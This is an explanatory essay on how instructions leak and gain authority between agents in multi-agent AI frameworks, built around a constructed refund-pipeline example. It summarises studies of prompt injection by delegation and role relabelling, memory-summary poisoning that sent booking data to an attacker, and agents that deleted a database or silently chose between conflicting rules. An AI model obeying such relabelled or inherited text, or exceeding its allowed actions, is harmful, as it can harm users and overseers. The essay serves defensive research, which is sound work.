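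If that prompt describes a customer refund tool, the researcher's input now contains the tool's name and call format. The tool may still reject the researcher's call, but an attacker who later gets text into that input can refer to the tool by name. Leftover prompt text can therefore make an injection easier even if no attacker put it there.

The post calls this kind of copying the default in most frameworks now in production. The documentation of three current frameworks shows more variety.

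According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code documentation, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context containing its own system prompt, the task, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the code repository's state. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, which covers the same mechanism for developers who build their own agents, adds that this context excludes the parent's system prompt and tool results.

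The exception is a fork, a subagent that copies the conversation so far and reuses its prompt. In recent versions, Claude can start a fork by default, and a developer who doesn't want this has to add a rule against it.

The project's instruction files are a borderline case, because their author addresses them to any agent working on the project but may have had only the main agent in mind. An ordinary subagent also receives lines that suit the agent that talks to the user, such as "summarise every change for me at the end". Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, which search code and gather background for a plan, skip these files to save time and money. Developers can also leave most of the files out for their own subagents.

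Inspect, a framework for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shares much more. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, the receiving agent at a handoff sees the whole message history, and when it finishes, Inspect appends its messages to the shared history. By default, Inspect removes only system messages, in both directions, because they "can easily confuse other agents", especially when they refer to tools or objectives that do not apply to the receiver. Inspect's developers thought this kind of prompt residue was common enough to change a default.

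However, Inspect identifies system messages by their role, so if the first agent has repeated one of its rules in an ordinary reply, the rule stays in the history. Calls to the first agent's tools also stay unless the developer adds a filter, which UK AISI says is sometimes necessary to avoid confusing the next agent about which tools it has.

Inspect also lets a developer run agents in a fixed sequence and choose what each one receives. The example in the documentation adds a system message ("You are an expert researcher.") and then passes the entire state to a planner, a searcher and a writer in turn. That message is harmless for all three, but a developer who makes it more specific without changing the rest of the code will give the same specific prompt to three agents with different jobs.

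OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents in code, treats a handoff as the new agent taking over the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the new agent sees the entire previous history unless the developer sets an input filter. The documentation for the JavaScript version gives the same default. *Handoffs* does not specify whether this history includes the first agent's own instructions.

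| Framework and mode | What the receiving agent gets from the sender by default | The sender's system prompt | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | a task message | withheld | the final report |
| Claude Code, fork | the conversation so far | reused | the final report |
| Inspect, handoff | the whole message history | removed | all new messages except system messages |
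| Inspect, agent used as a tool | one string of text | withheld | the last message |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, handoff | the whole conversation history | not specified | nothing by default, as the new agent takes over |

The blog post is therefore right about conversation history in two of these frameworks, but its claim about system prompts is too broad. Claude Code does not pass them to an ordinary subagent, and Inspect removes them at a handoff.

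How far a piece of text travels between agents depends on which agents see which messages. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, measured this for personal data. They gave one agent a made-up document containing private details, had a second agent try to extract those details over up to ten rounds, and varied the connections within groups of four to six agents. Fully connected groups and rings built around a central agent leaked the most, while chains and trees leaked the least. Most leaks happened in the first few rounds.

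Liu and colleagues studied disclosure to an attacker, so their rates don't carry over to leftover instructions, which nobody is trying to extract. The effect of the connections between agents probably does carry over, because either kind of text can reach an agent only in a message that agent sees.

### When a model writes the handoff

When a subagent starts with a fresh context, the harness doesn't copy the parent's prompt into it, but a model still selects what to pass on. In Anthropic's SDK, a developer can pass information from parent to subagent only through the task prompt, so Anthropic advises including any file paths, error messages and decisions that the subagent needs.

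The main agent's model writes the subagent's task prompt with its own instructions in context. These might include the user's request, notes on which subagent does what, and advice on writing a good prompt. The model has to work out what the subagent needs, which may be very different from what is useful to the main agent. If it copies something by mistake, the subagent receives that text as part of its task, in a message the harness labels as the user's.

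An agent can also repeat its instructions in its answer. If a developer asks an agent to give reasons for its decisions, the obvious reason for a decision based on a rule is the rule itself. The rule then becomes part of the output, and starting a fresh context or removing system messages doesn't remove it. Claude Code puts a subagent's report under a header that marks any instructions inside as the subagent's words, with no authority from the user, but the rule still remains in the main agent's context.

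A summary can keep a rule but omit who issued it and which agent it applied to. Suppose a conversation opens with a system message telling the policy agent, "You may approve amounts under 5000 without confirmation." Once the conversation gets too long, a model condenses it and writes, "Amounts under 5000 don't need confirmation." The summary is arguably accurate, but it drops the word "you" and the role label, so the rule now reads like a fact about the shop. An agent that receives only the summary can't tell that the rule came from a system message or that it was addressed to the policy agent.

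This can happen at several points in agent frameworks. In Anthropic's SDK, the main agent may summarise a subagent's report in its own response unless the developer asks for the exact text. OpenAI's SDK has an experimental setting, off by default, that collapses the earlier transcript into a single summary message under the assistant role. The examples of a repeated rule and a lossy summary are inferred from how handoffs work rather than taken from recorded incidents, so they show what can happen but not how often.

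### Do models keep instructions with the right agent?

The evidence is better for prompts that models write for other agents. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on 110 scenarios. In each one, a model receives a description of a team of two to six agents with defined jobs, such as a coder and a reviewer, along with 7 to 13 text fragments in shuffled order. It has to give each agent a prompt that contains only what that agent needs.

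Every scenario includes one fragment that no subagent needs, such as advice on writing prompts. A typical tip recommends consistent, descriptive tag names and nested tags for content with a natural hierarchy. It helps only the model writing the prompts, so a copy in a subagent's prompt is a clear case of prompt residue that occurs without an attacker.

Most of the other fragments belong to particular roles. In one scenario, a theorist writes an analysis of a mathematical problem and a reviewer judges it. The fragment that begins with an order to produce the analysis belongs only to the theorist, and the one that begins with an order to review it belongs only to the reviewer. A request to report back at the end of each turn belongs to every agent except the dispatcher, which receives the reports.

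Each scenario comes in two formats. In the assignment task, the model lists the numbers of the fragments for each role. In the writing task, it writes the prompts. Both tasks use the same fragments, so comparing them can reveal models that select the right fragments but don't stick to that selection when they write the prompts. Each model did both tasks for every scenario with the fragments in two orders, for a total of 14,520 responses.

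A response passes only if every role has all the fragments it needs and no others. This is easy to check in the assignment task. For the writing task, Sun and colleagues used a program that identifies each fragment by the one-, two- and three-word phrases that distinguish it from the rest. A required fragment counts as present if at least 70% of these phrases are in the prompt, and an unwanted fragment counts as leaked if at least 30% are. The program's results matched human labels in 712 of 716 cases.

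Sun and colleagues also counted leaks. Let FPₑ be the number of times that response e gives a role a fragment it should not have. With N responses, the overall leakage is:

L = (1/N) × Σ FPₑ

The paper prints L as a percentage, and its average over all models is 217.9%. That figure is a count of about 2.2 leaks per response, not a share of responses or of fragments. If a model gives two unwanted fragments to one role and three to another, that single response contributes five leaks, which the paper's notation would show as 500%. The 217.9% comes from the assignment task alone. Here are the results for some of the models, with leaks as plain counts:

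| Model | Passed, assignment | Passed, writing | Passed, combined | Copies of the planted tip per assignment | All leaks per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 33 | 18.6% | 15.8% | 17.2% | 0.72 | 2.18 |

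One very weak model, GPT-5.4 Nano, accounts for much of the average leak count. Only 18.3% of the fragments it handed out belonged where it put them, which works out to roughly 20 leaks per response. The other 32 models average about 1.6.

The pass rates also make the prompts look worse than they probably were. In the assignment task, GPT-5.5 included 96.2% of the required fragments and put 96.2% of what it included in the right place, but passed only 55.5% of the time. This is because the average scenario requires about 13 correct placements, and a single error fails the whole response. That rule makes sense if one misplaced instruction can do damage, but a 17.2% pass rate does not mean that models got most of the placements wrong.

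A model can have a low leak count because it shares very little. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest count in the table, but it left out more than a third of the fragments that its subagents needed. Across 27 of the models, between 12% and 45% of the roles that needed a project's shared background did not receive it, depending on the team's layout and the type of role. Giving every fragment to every role, which resembles copying the whole context, would pass none of the scenarios.

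Newer models were not reliably better. The GPT-5.6 models are among the most recent in the ranking, but the best of them, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 42.7% of the time, well below the older GPT-5.5. In the assignment task, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the planted tip to about one role per response, compared with one role in every 44 responses for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 is strong at programming but scored a combined 13.9%, lower than the 19.1% for Opus 4.7.

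Some models performed very differently when selecting than when writing. GPT-5.4 passed 25.5% of assignments but only 2.3% of writing tasks, and its copies of the planted tip rose from 0.47 to 1.75 per response. Its selections were evidently a poor guide to what it would write. But GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better at writing, so not all models have this weakness.

Sun and colleagues tried some common ways to improve the results, each on only a few models. Showing Gemini 3.5 Flash a worked example raised its pass rate by 80 percentage points with teams of two but had little effect with teams of five. Two other small models stayed at zero even with an example. Asking three small models to first list which fragments each subagent needed did not raise any of their pass rates. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.3% at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium and 53.3% at high. When the researchers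 increased the number of planted fragments from none to three, the average for six models rose to 1.22 leaks per response.

Some misplaced fragments would matter more than a tip about tags. In scenarios where one pair of agents works on a plan and another on a solution, models sometimes sent the planners the instructions for the solution file, or sent the other pair the instructions for the plan. Sun and colleagues also describe a coder that receives the private tests meant for a reviewer. The coder's model can then write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. The tests do harm by revealing information, even if the coder never follows them as instructions, so residue can't always be clearly separated from disclosure.

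Sun and colleagues examined the prompts without running the subagents, so their leak counts measure how often an agent would have been exposed to someone else's instructions, not how often it would have followed them. They wrote the answer key and checked it within their own team, so outsiders might draw some boundaries differently. The scoring program can mark down a good paraphrase of a required fragment and could presumably miss a leak that a model had reworded. Every scenario is a loop in which one agent produces something and another criticises it, so the results are weaker evidence about a plain sequence such as the refund pipeline.

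### Why can't the receiver sort it out?

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argue that an agent receiving free text has no reliable way to recognise text that was not meant for it. Agents that communicate in free text lack a dependable picture of what the other knows or needs. The receiver cannot tell what the sender included deliberately from what the sender should have removed, and it may pass both on to the next agent.

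The argument concerns confidential data, such as one client's details appearing in a reply to another client. It extends to leftover instructions because, in both cases, the text doesn't show what the sender intended. A sentence about a refund threshold reads the same whether the policy agent meant it as an order, an explanation or neither.

Omissions are also harder to notice in free text. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for flights to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in an accurate sentence that omits the departure airport and travel class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. In a structured form, the two fields would have been visibly empty, and the booking agent would have asked for the missing details.

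A schema helps less against surplus text than against missing data. Software can easily detect an empty airport field, but an unnecessary sentence in a notes field is still valid text. Reid and colleagues accept that a schema limits this kind of leak but doesn't eliminate it.

In the refund pipeline, the policy agent's threshold can reach the payment agent as follows:

1. The developer writes "Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation" in the policy agent's system prompt, meaning cents.
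2. The intake agent passes on a request for $30 as 3000.
3. The policy agent compares the two numbers and marks the refund as needing no confirmation. Its schema also has a notes field for the reason, and the model fills it with the rule: "Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation."
4. The validator accepts the record, since any text is valid in the notes field.
5. The harness puts the whole record into the payment agent's context as a user message.

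No attacker was involved, and the policy agent made the right decision and explained it honestly. But in transit, the sentence lost its system label and any sign that it was written for the policy agent. It never included a unit, because the developer was thinking in cents and saw no need to say so.

If the amount in the sentence is read as dollars, the sentence exempts every payment the tool can make except one of exactly $5,000, which conflicts with the payment agent's own $100 rule. The two rules give the same result for the $30 refund. But if the payment agent handles the next refunds in the same conversation, the sentence will still be in its context when a request for $200 arrives.

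## Why does the receiving agent treat inherited text as an instruction?

When the $200 request arrives, the payment agent's context contains both its own $100 rule and the policy agent's leftover sentence. Any of three reasons could lead it to pay without asking anyone.

The harness may have shown the sentence under a role with too much authority, so the model obeyed a wrong label. The label may have been correct, but the model misjudged it because the sentence sounds like something a developer would write. Or the label may have mattered very little, because the sentence answers exactly the question the payment agent is working on and nothing in the context shows that the developer wrote it for a different agent.

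The repair depends on which explanation is right. Correcting the labels doesn't help if the model ignores them, and training a model to follow labels can make the problem worse if the harness attaches the wrong ones.

### When the harness changes the label

He and colleagues give role relabelling a precise notation. They sort the messages a model receives into three levels of authority:

tool < user < system-effective

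The system-effective level covers everything that a harness places above an ordinary user message, such as a system prompt or a subagent's definition file. For a piece of content c, P(c) is the level at which c first enters the system. The harness may then carry c through several new contexts, and Pₖ(c) is the level at which it shows c after k such steps. An escalation has occurred if:

Pₖ(c) > P(c)

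P(c) is fixed by how the text arrived, for instance whether an agent opened a file or the harness loaded it at the start. The definition of escalation covers only the text's level, so an escalation can occur even if the model ignores the text and nothing bad happens.

Suppose the intake agent in the refund pipeline uses a tool to fetch customers' emails, and one email contains the phrase "please treat as urgent". The phrase enters the pipeline with the privilege level of tool output. If the intake agent copies it into a record and the harness passes that record to the policy agent as a user message, the phrase gains user-level privilege even though no attacker was involved.

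The leftover threshold moves in the other direction, from the policy agent's system prompt to a user message for the payment agent, so its level in this notation falls. The notation has one scale for the whole system and can't express that a rule had authority over one agent and none over another. It also has no level for a model's own output. It therefore works best for text that a main agent copies from a tool result, and doesn't specify what level a task should have if the main agent wrote it from scratch.

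To test what relabelling can do, He and colleagues attacked six coding harnesses, each running one model, such as Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They chose 13 attack objectives, including stealing a credential and deleting a database. The attacker controlled only files in a code repository, so the hostile text always entered at the tool level. The harmful code was plainly readable, so a model that inspected it could see what the code did.

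As a baseline, the researchers tried three known kinds of injection that stay at the tool level, with up to ten attempts for each. In full-access mode, where the harness carries out actions without review, the most effective kind succeeded in 9 of the 78 combinations of harness and objective, 7 of them in Gemini CLI. The researchers then got the main agent to delegate the harmful task to a subagent, where the harness presented it as a user message. This succeeded in all 78 combinations, again with at most ten attempts each. Delegation also misled the automatic permission reviewers that some harnesses offer.

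Ten attempts are generous, and the success rate for a single attempt varied a good deal:

| Harness, with full access | Average attempts per objective | Success per attempt | Success once relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 1.38 | 72.5% | 96.2% |
| Kimi | 1.54 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 1.62 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code | 1.62 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Claude Code | 3.15 | 31.7% | 100% |

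These averages imply about 134 attempts. The task reached a subagent in about 81 of them, and 78 of those succeeded. Nearly all the failures therefore happened before any relabelling, because the main agent did not pass the task on. In Claude Code, the main agent did not pass the task on in 28 of the 41 attempts, but all 13 tasks that reached a subagent succeeded. In one of those 13, the subagent ran a script that deleted a database, and only then warned about the deletion and asked whether it was intended.

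The success rates after relabelling are uncertain because each comes from only 13 or 14 delegations. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all 13 delegations about once in every 18 such tests. The difference from the baseline is still too large to be due to chance.

### Text that returns in a later session

A harness can also relabel text when only one agent is involved. Some let an agent save a goal or schedule a task, then later show the saved text to the same agent as a user message. He et al. tested four such features across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and achieved all 13 objectives with each.

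Li and colleagues distinguish between text that rises in role and text that outlasts its session. They describe each source of context by its content s, its role ρ and its scope σ, which can be a single session, a project or all of one person's projects. When text from source j turns up in source k, it has risen in role if ρⱼ < ρₖ and widened in scope if σⱼ < σₖ.

Text can cause trouble when it is applied more widely than its writer intended, even if its role stays the same. If a shop employee tells the payment agent "I've checked this one, no need to confirm" about a refund and the agent saves that as a memory, the sentence may come back as a user message with the next refund. The user label is correct because the employee wrote the sentence, but they meant it only for the first refund.

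Li and colleagues examined 12 harnesses with a tool that uses language models to search the source code for sources from which a harness loads text. The tool planted a random marker in each candidate source, started the agent and looked for the marker in what the harness sent to the model. This confirmed 282 of the 463 candidates. About 65% of the confirmed sources entered the context in the system role, and about 90% had a scope wider than one session.

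The paper describes all 282 places as vulnerable to attack, but the marker test shows only that text in them reaches the model. That finding doesn't depend on an attacker, so it applies equally to a developer's forgotten note. To test whether text could also move from a weaker source to a stronger one, Li and colleagues listed 1,761 pairs in which it would gain a stronger role, a wider scope or both. For each pair, they planted an instruction in the weaker source telling the agent to copy a harmless request into the stronger one. They then removed the planted instruction and restarted the agent with an unrelated task.

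With GPT-5.5, the request reached the context through 1,315 of the pairs, and the agent acted on it in 1,034 cases. The requests were for things like adding a tag to the reply, so these counts don't estimate how often agents would follow a harmful request.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline include changes meant to reduce the problem.

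Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed text gaining both role and scope. The group built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developing agents, and turned on its memory feature. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

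In the demonstration, a user gave the assistant a link to a web page that contained hidden instructions. The instructions imitated the format of the summariser's own prompt, and the model included them in its summary. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking and sent the details to the attacker's server. The summarising model had misidentified the source of the text, and the harness had then moved the text from the tool level to what was effectively the system level.

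Unit 42 had left Bedrock's guardrails off, and it does not consider the case a vulnerability in the platform. Amazon says its guardrail against prompt attacks is effective, and Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can mitigate this attack.

A user's genuine remark could become an instruction in the same way, without an attacker planting anything. Bedrock's default template includes an instruction to the summarising model never to forget any detail of the conversation. If a traveller says "no need to check with me" about one small change, the model could record it in the summary as a standing instruction.

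### When the model misjudges the role

A correct label doesn't help if the model ignores it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker mainly by how a text sounds. They call it role confusion when text gains a role's authority by imitating that role.

They tested this by measuring how models represent roles internally. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five role labels, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical under every label, the probe could learn only the differences that the label itself caused.

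Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a short chat about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. The probe gave the reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labeled the whole chat as user text. The model's internal representation of the reasoning barely changed with the label.

In a larger test with four models, the researchers labeled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The probe still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. This is close to what happens when an agent reads a web page containing a sentence written like a request.

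The probe's readings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. The command was the same in every trial, but the text around it varied, and some versions claimed that the user had written the command. The agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group of trials where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it rated the command most like user text.

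In another experiment, Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests, written to sound like the target model's own. The attack succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded the reasoning to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

These experiments used hostile text, but the explanation would also apply to prompt text left in by accident. The policy agent's threshold sounds like part of a system prompt because it was part of one. Ye and colleagues didn't test leftover prompt text, and they probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

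The baseline in He et al. suggests that newer models are harder to fool by imitation. Two of the three tool-level attacks, fake reasoning and text formatted to look like a user's message, failed on every objective in five of the six harnesses. In the sixth, Gemini CLI, fake reasoning achieved four objectives and the fake user message achieved three. The models often identified the text as an injection.

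That doesn't mean newer models track roles correctly. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injection either by perceiving that the text came from a tool or by recognising a kind of attack it saw in training. The results from He and colleagues are consistent with either explanation. A leftover rule written in good faith doesn't resemble an attack, so a model that relies on recognising attacks has no basis for rejecting it.

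Role confusion can also weaken the rule that should take priority. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly a model represented text as belonging to the system role and found that this declined steadily with distance from the start of the input. Adding system labels further down made no difference. If the payment agent's $100 rule comes near the end of a long system prompt, the model may not give it the full weight of a system instruction.

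### When nothing shows whose rule it is

Even a model that reads every label correctly has to determine whether a sentence requires anything of it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* splits the meaning of a message m in context C into two components. The instruction component ψ_I(m, C) is the behaviour the message calls for, and the data component ψ_D(m, C) is content the model only has to process. The instruction component can be a directive to act or a constraint on what the model may do.

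The sentence "Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation" contains no command. For an agent asked to list the shop's policies, it is data. But the payment agent has just received an amount and must decide whether to ask a human, so the same sentence serves as permission not to ask. To use it this way, the model only has to accept it as a true statement about how the shop handles refunds, which is sensible to check before making a payment. The model doesn't have to mistake it for a system message.

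The payment agent's context doesn't show that the shop has separate rules for separate agents. The model therefore has little basis for checking whether the rule applies to it, although a careful employee in the same position might ask.

Role labels are too coarse to solve this. Zhang and colleagues define an instruction as the smallest unit of language that influences a model's behaviour, so one message can contain several. Existing systems give each message a single role from a short list fixed during training. The policy agent's record contains an amount, a decision and a leftover rule, all under one user label. If the harness gave the record the lower-ranked tool role, the rule would lose its authority, but so would any payment request in the same message.

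Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, describes a broader version of the problem called trust inheritance, in which a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it. Models infer an intention from the form and context of a text, even when it contains no explicit command, and may answer with something close to an implementation. Later steps can then treat the inferred intention as if someone had authorised it.

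The evidence for this is limited. Schwarz catalogued 41 risk patterns, mostly by sending text to models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash between 20 August and 10 September 2025. No output reached a tool or another system, so the tests show that models write text in the form of an action, but not that an agent would carry it out. Much newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

A model that chooses between two rules will probably not mention the choice. Laddha and colleagues used a keyword search to check replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, and found that at most 2.92% pointed out the conflict or hedged. Someone at the shop who read the payment agent's replies would see a completed refund and no sign that a second rule existed.

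### How much does the label explain?

He and colleagues attribute the effect of delegation to the role label. In their opening example, GPT-5.5 in Codex read a request in a repository file to start a server. The model inspected the program, saw that it would let outsiders run commands, and refused. When the researchers then had the main agent delegate the task, a subagent running the same model started the server.

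Delegation changed the wording and surrounding context as well as the label. The subagent received a short, direct task instead of a passage in a file. The main agent that refused had inspected the program, but the subagent started with a fresh context and ran the program without inspecting it. The subagent may have complied because it did not know what the program did, and it might have done the same if the task had arrived as a tool result.

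Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that this missing knowledge matters a great deal. They put the hostile text in a subagent's system prompt, which gave it the highest level. When the prompt spelled out the harmful step, the attack achieved 46 of the 78 objectives with full access, and none in Claude Code. When the prompt referred to the step without showing what it did, the attack achieved all 78. The level was the same both times, so the difference must come from what the subagent could see.

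The openly harmful system prompt also did worse than the delegated user message, which achieved all 78 despite its lower level. That comparison is less clean because the user in the system-prompt test had asked for something harmless, which gave the subagent a reason to reject the extra step as irrelevant.

Measurements by Ye et al. give another reason for doubt. Changing the label on users' messages from "user" to "tool" lowered the probe's "user" reading from 99.7% to 87.6% in one model and from 88.2% to 85.2% in another. If the label has so little effect on how a model represents text, changing it back should also have little effect. The agents in He et al. may have used models that are more sensitive to labels. If not, most of the effect must come from the new wording and the missing context.

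Laddha and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the label, because they kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. When a line from the user conflicted with a line from a tool result, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed the user's line in 68.6% of the replies that followed either one. For the largest Qwen model, the figure was 73.2% without a thinking step and 65.0% with one. A model with no preference would score 50%, so a line has a moderate advantage when it arrives as a user message. Some of that advantage may come from wording, because the tool's line also had a short heading that named its source.

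In a stricter comparison, Laddha and colleagues put the same policy either in the real system message or in a user message under a heading that called it the operator's policy. The effect depended on the model and the task:

- When the policy came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, the system role made the policy less likely to win in every model tested, by between 6 and 49 percentage points. The system message also holds the descriptions of the tools, and their presence may be part of the reason.
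- In other kinds of task, the higher role helped the two gpt-oss models by 11 to 26 points, again with the policy first.
- When the policy came last, the gpt-oss models followed it about 88% of the time in the higher role, compared with 54% to 63% as labeled user text.

A role label alone can make a large difference to whether a model treats text as an instruction, at least if its developer trained it to rank roles. Position also matters, because a delegated task is usually the latest message in the subagent's context. Models that give more weight to later messages would therefore be more likely to follow the task, whatever its label.

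These results come from open models making harmless choices, so we can't assume they hold for commercial agents facing a dangerous request. But they make it doubtful that the label alone raised the number of objectives He and colleagues achieved from 9 to 78.

An experiment could settle this by varying label, wording and context separately. Take one task that a main agent refused when it appeared in a file, and give it to a new agent in eight versions:

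| What changes | One setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | tool result | user message |
| Wording | as in the file | as the main agent rewrote it |
| Context | no background | what the main agent found when it inspected the code |

Every version should open with the same neutral messages, put the task last, and be run many times without stopping at the first success. If the label is the main cause, agents will comply far more often with user messages than with tool results, even when they have the background. If missing context is the main cause, agents without the background will often comply with tool results too, and agents with it will refuse user messages.

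*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) uses part of this design. It distinguishes a main agent that forwards a task unchanged from one that rephrases it or leaves out sensitive context. Comparing the two could help show how much the rewriting matters. But the receiving agent never sees the main agent's reasoning in either case, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the label from that of the missing reasoning. By default, the main agent's system prompt puts it under pressure, such as a deadline, which may affect what it passes on.

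He et al. and Ye et al. mainly studied attacks, and Laddha et al. used artificial conflicts, so none of them measured how often an agent follows a non-malicious rule left over from another agent. A shop with no attacker would want to run the same eight versions with the leftover threshold in place of the hostile task.

### What do the developers' rules say about other agents?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* has no role for another agent, so the authority of an agent's text depends largely on the role the harness assigns to it. A task that a main agent writes for a subagent has a user's authority if it arrives in a user message, but no authority by default if it arrives as a tool result. The same applies to the report that the subagent sends back.

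He et al. trace relabelling attacks to the assumption that role labels show where text came from. OpenAI's rules never guaranteed that text in the user role came from a person, so a harness that puts another agent's words in a user message is using the role as OpenAI defines it. The mistake is to treat the label as proof that a person wrote or approved the text.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to He and colleagues, it includes a related ranking of the parties Claude should answer to, but the ranking is explicitly not strict. This flexibility could help if the model uses it to disregard a rule that makes no sense for its job, but it also makes it harder for a developer to predict which of two conflicting rules the model will follow.

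Claude Code's header marks a subagent's report as lacking the user's authority, but the task sent to the subagent has no such limit. The main agent has to pass on some authority when it delegates, because a subagent that treated the task purely as information would have no reason to carry it out. But one user label covers both the task and anything else the main agent copied into the message.

For the $200 refund, OpenAI's ranking gives priority to the payment agent's own rule, because a system prompt outranks a user message. But the model has to detect the conflict. If it treats "Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation" as an exception to the $100 rule, it can pay the $200 without apparently breaking either rule.

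## When does a faulty handoff count as privilege escalation?

A missing unit and a leftover sentence can combine in a single payment. Suppose a customer asks the shop for $49.50 back:

1. The intake agent writes 4950, meaning cents.
2. The policy agent compares 4950 with its threshold of 5000 and correctly marks the refund as needing no confirmation. In the notes field it gives its reason: "Amounts under 5000 need no confirmation."
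3. The payment agent reads 4950 as dollars. Its own system prompt tells it to ask a human about any payment above $100, so it should ask about this one.
4. The sentence in the notes field seems to cover the case, because 4950 is less than 5000. The payment agent treats it as an exception to the $100 rule and asks nobody.
5. The payment tool accepts $4,950, which is below its limit of $5,000. The customer receives a hundred times what the shop owed.

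Nobody attacked the shop, and every record passed its schema. With the unit error alone, the payment agent would have asked a human to confirm $4,950. With the leftover sentence alone, the agent would have paid $49.50, which no rule requires it to confirm. The sentence removed the check that had the best chance of catching the unit error. (The policy agent's mark could also have led the payment agent to skip the question, but the sentence adds a general rule that appears to fit.)

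This constructed example shows how the faults can combine, not how often they do. Whether it counts as privilege escalation depends on the definition. Researchers have proposed definitions based on the text, the action, and the people behind the action.

### By level: did the text gain authority?

He et al. count it as privilege escalation when a harness shows text at a higher privilege level than the text had when it entered the system. The leftover sentence dropped from system level to user level, so it doesn't count.

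If the record is the same content as the customer's email, the amount does count as privilege escalation, because it rose from tool level to user level. But that also happens in every refund the shop pays correctly, so it can't be what went wrong here.

The leftover sentence did gain power over the payment agent, though. It had none when the developer wrote it, but it ended up exempting that agent from a rule. The developer could have given the instruction to both agents but gave it to only one. An instruction's authority therefore depends on whom it is addressed to as well as on its rank, and the definition covers only rank.

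One possible repair is to record a level for each agent separately. Let P(c, i) be the level that the author of text c gave it over agent i, with "none" as the lowest value, and let V(c, i) be the level at which the harness shows c to agent i. An escalation has then occurred if, for some agent i:

V(c, i) > P(c, i)

For the payment agent, the leftover sentence goes from "none" to "user", so it counts as privilege escalation. The repaired definition is strict enough to also cover a stray tip about formatting prompts that a subagent receives and ignores, because it depends on what the subagent is exposed to, whether or not the text has any effect.

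### By action: did the agent do more than the request needed?

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access that its task requires. For a user's request q, let T(q) be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates privilege if it takes an action τ for which:

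τ ∉ T(q)

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with all their arguments. For the refund, T(q) contains a payment of $49.50 to this customer. A payment of $4,950 is a different action, so it is an escalation.

A $40 payment also counts as privilege escalation, although the agent needs less authority to make it. An unnecessary look at the customer's order history would count too. Because messages are actions, the policy agent had already escalated in step 2, when it sent a sentence that the task didn't need.

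The definition doesn't cover omissions. Suppose the shop owes a customer $200, and the payment agent reads the amount correctly but skips the confirmation because of the leftover sentence. The payment belongs to T(q), and the agent's only fault is that it didn't ask a human. The definition applies only to actions the agent takes, so it doesn't count this failure as privilege escalation.

Ji and colleagues concede that T(q) is often unknown in advance, and they treat it as the answer of an imagined oracle that always knows what the user's request requires. Their formula therefore covers the $4,950 payment, even though it happened without adversarial input and they assume that agents escalate only when such input prompts them to.

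### By principal: did everyone behind the action have permission?

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use the term principal for a user or agent that can author information. A document or database counts through its recorded author. Let I(e, a) be the set of principals whose information affected action a during execution e, whether it supplied a value or helped determine which action the agent took. Let Pₜ(u, a) mean that principal u has permission for a at time t, when the system carries out the action. By their definition, the action "escalates privilege iff there exists an influencing principal" u such that:

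u ∈ I(e, a) and ¬Pₜ(u, a)

"Iff" means "if and only if". A single influencing principal without permission is enough.

In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. Ava chose the task and Ben's report supplied only the status, but both of them influenced the update, so both need permission to make it.

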